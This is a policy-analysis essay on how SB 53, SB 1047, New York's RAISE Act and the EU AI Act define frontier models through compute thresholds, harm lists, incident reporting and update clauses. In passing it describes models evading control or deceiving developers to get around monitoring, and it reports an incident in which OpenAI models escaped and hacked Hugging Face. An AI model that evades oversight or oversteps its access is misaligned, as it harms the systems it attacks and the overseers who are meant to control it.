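The American law SB 53 defines a "frontier model" by training compute alone, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and its duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents apply only to frontier models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore falls outside them, however capable it is. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but not the compute a model uses while answering. Some of these Claude models may therefore be covered if McCandlish's figures left out later training.

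Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model near the legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP has crossed it. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

Legislators who want to correct a threshold also have to decide what it is for. They would have to raise it as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it as methods improve if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and calls for adjusting it to account for better algorithms and hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. SB 53 is clearer about its target, since its yearly review is meant to keep the definition on models at the frontier. Its opening findings acknowledge that models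 behind the frontier may one day need another law.

The EU has some protection against a badly placed threshold for systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 gives state officials no similar power.

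### Cost and revenue conditions

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and compute to decide which models to regulate. He thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

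The cost condition would have weakened the bill over time. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $200 million when the law took effect. If the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.35-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could do the same run for less than $100 million after about two years and four months. The law would then not cover the developer's model, even though the model would be at least as dangerous as those already covered.

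Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, although the new law also uses a compute threshold. It replaces SB 1047's cost condition with a revenue condition, so falling prices no longer affect how the law applies. However, a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue would avoid the heaviest duties even if it trained the largest model in the world.

New York's legislators tried to cover cheaper models more directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have covered a small model that had learned most of its abilities from a large one. The governor negotiated a rewrite, and the final New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such clause.

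### Definitions by harm

The state texts also name the disasters they are meant to prevent. The table compares SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), the two versions of the RAISE Act, and SB 53 (reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act |
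|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Scale | "Mass casualties" or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creating or using one | Creating or using one | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one |
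| Cyberattacks and crimes | Attacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight | Crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful oversight |
| Loss of control | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | A model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Anything else | Other harms of similar gravity | No | No |

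A legal definition based on the amount of harm, such as fifty deaths, does not go out of date when training methods change. But SB 53 and the final RAISE Act refer to a "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm, so the developer, rather than the legislature, has to forecast whether its model could contribute to it.

The evidence on biological weapons shows how hard that judgement is. Models beat virologists on written tests, which suggests they could give expert-level help, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. Two companies could look at the same results and honestly disagree about whether their models pose a catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about such risks but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

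All these definitions except New York's 2025 version exclude information that people could get elsewhere, which resembles the idea of uplift. The definitions differ on which sources count. SB 1047 excluded anything an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source "other than a covered model", so a developer could have pointed to a smaller model, outside the law, that gave the same help. SB 53 excludes only information available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company can't defend its model by saying that a rival's model is already as dangerous.

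A fixed list can still miss a danger nobody anticipated. SB 1047 included a clause for other grave harms, which left developers less certain about what the bill covered.

### Published frameworks and safety tests

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted such policies voluntarily, but under the law the state can enforce them.

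Legislators need much less foresight when safeguards are due only once a test finds that a model can help make a weapon, because they don't have to predict when that will happen. They do have to trust the company's test and its definition of danger, since SB 53 sets no minimum standard for either. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

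The dispute over whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" shows how much room this leaves for disagreement. Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This may become the most useful requirement in either law if AI models speed up companies' research long before the companies release them. But the summaries are confidential, so outside researchers can't check them.

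Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that officials will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and their own suspicions to find violations. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would also have banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act contain no such ban, so a company that honestly reports a serious risk and follows its own framework may release the model anyway.

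New York also cut its maximum fines between the 2025 version and the final one, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. At its May 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for Anthropic, 3% of turnover, would be about $1.4 billion at that rate.

### Incident reports

Incident reports let a government learn from events it did not predict, if the reporting law covers the relevant events. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

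SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act defined incidents broadly. They included theft of a model's parameters, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, theft or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

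SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No one died. OpenAI's duty to report the event would have depended on whether the models had used deception of this kind and whether they were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An escape like this is the sort of early warning legislators would want, and the broader definition in the earlier bills fits it much better.

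### Clauses for updating the law

All these texts provide for revision, but they differ in who can make the change.

| Text | Who reviews the definitions | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission, through a delegated act |
| SB 1047 | A state agency, every year from 2027 | The agency, with approval from a new board |
| SB 53 | The Department of Technology, every year from 2027 | The legislature |
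| RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, every year from 2028 | The legislature, though the office may add reporting duties |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers an existing law gives it, without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to use delegated acts to amend the threshold "when necessary". An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September. The power to act quickly has therefore made little difference so far. This may be partly because companies want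 to know which rules will apply before they spend money on a model.

California's method is slower by design. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect just under a year later, on 1 January 2026 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature acted on them at the same pace, a new definition would apply from about January 2028. Between those two dates, time horizons would grow tenfold at METR's latest rate.

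The RAISE Act has taken even longer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and the final amendment followed in March 2026. Between June 2025 and September 2026, the longest measured time horizon grew from about two hours to about 40 hours.

The Department of Technology also has to consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before training and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on compute is simple and developers can apply it before training, but outsiders would find it hard to verify. A capability score is easier for outsiders to check, but only once a model is public. They could check perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed, only if they had access to the model. Otherwise, they would have to trust the developer's figures. A combination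 may work better than any single measure. Compute would determine early which developers must run tests, and the test results would determine what they must do next.

### Licences and federal law

A stronger approach is to make developers get permission before they release a model. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues from both parties published a framework for extreme risks. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a potential licensing scheme for systems above a compute threshold. The senators focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and officials would have checked a model's safeguards against these before it went on sale.

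Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearing at which Amodei testified, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, again defined as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and would bar developers from releasing them without taking part in the testing. Neither proposal has become law.

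Compulsory testing would give officials evidence that SB 53 leaves with the companies. It would also make the quality of that evidence more important. A government tester that used only written questions in 2025 might have blocked models that gave novices little help in a laboratory. One that relied on the laboratory trial would have waited many months for results. A small office could also delay useful models because it had too many to test.

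Without a federal law, the states have set the rules, and the Trump administration wants to stop them. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes a White House executive order aimed at curbing such state laws and warns that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts. In April 2026 it was still promoting a single federal law to replace the state laws. California and New York have prepared for a milder outcome by allowing their officials to accept federal incident reporting in place of state reporting if the federal standard is at least as strict.

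The table sets out what each device assumes about the future and how it would fare if that assumption were wrong.

| Device | Forecast it relies on | If progress is faster than expected | If progress is slower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Dangerous models need at least this much compute, and few others use it | Better methods put dangerous models below the line, while larger runs put too many models above it | Few models cross the line, so the law costs little and does little |
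| Cost or revenue condition | Only rich developers can build dangerous models | Cheap models and start-ups with little revenue escape | Small companies avoid costs that would have bought little safety |
| Definition by harm | Developers can foresee the harm, and the list is complete | Harm comes before good tests exist, or in a form not on the list | Developers keep assessing risks that remain remote |
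| Published framework | Company tests detect danger in time | A model passes a threshold before its safeguards are ready, or the company moves the threshold | Companies pay for tests that find little |
| Incident reports | Smaller incidents come before a catastrophe | The first event serious enough to report may be the catastrophe | Officials receive few reports, at little cost |
| Licence or compulsory test | Officials can judge a model before its release | Officials fall behind or approve models using outdated tests | Useful models wait for approval with little gain in safety |
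| Updating clause | Officials can revise the law before it is out of date | New definitions are obsolete when they take effect | Officials have time to correct mistakes |
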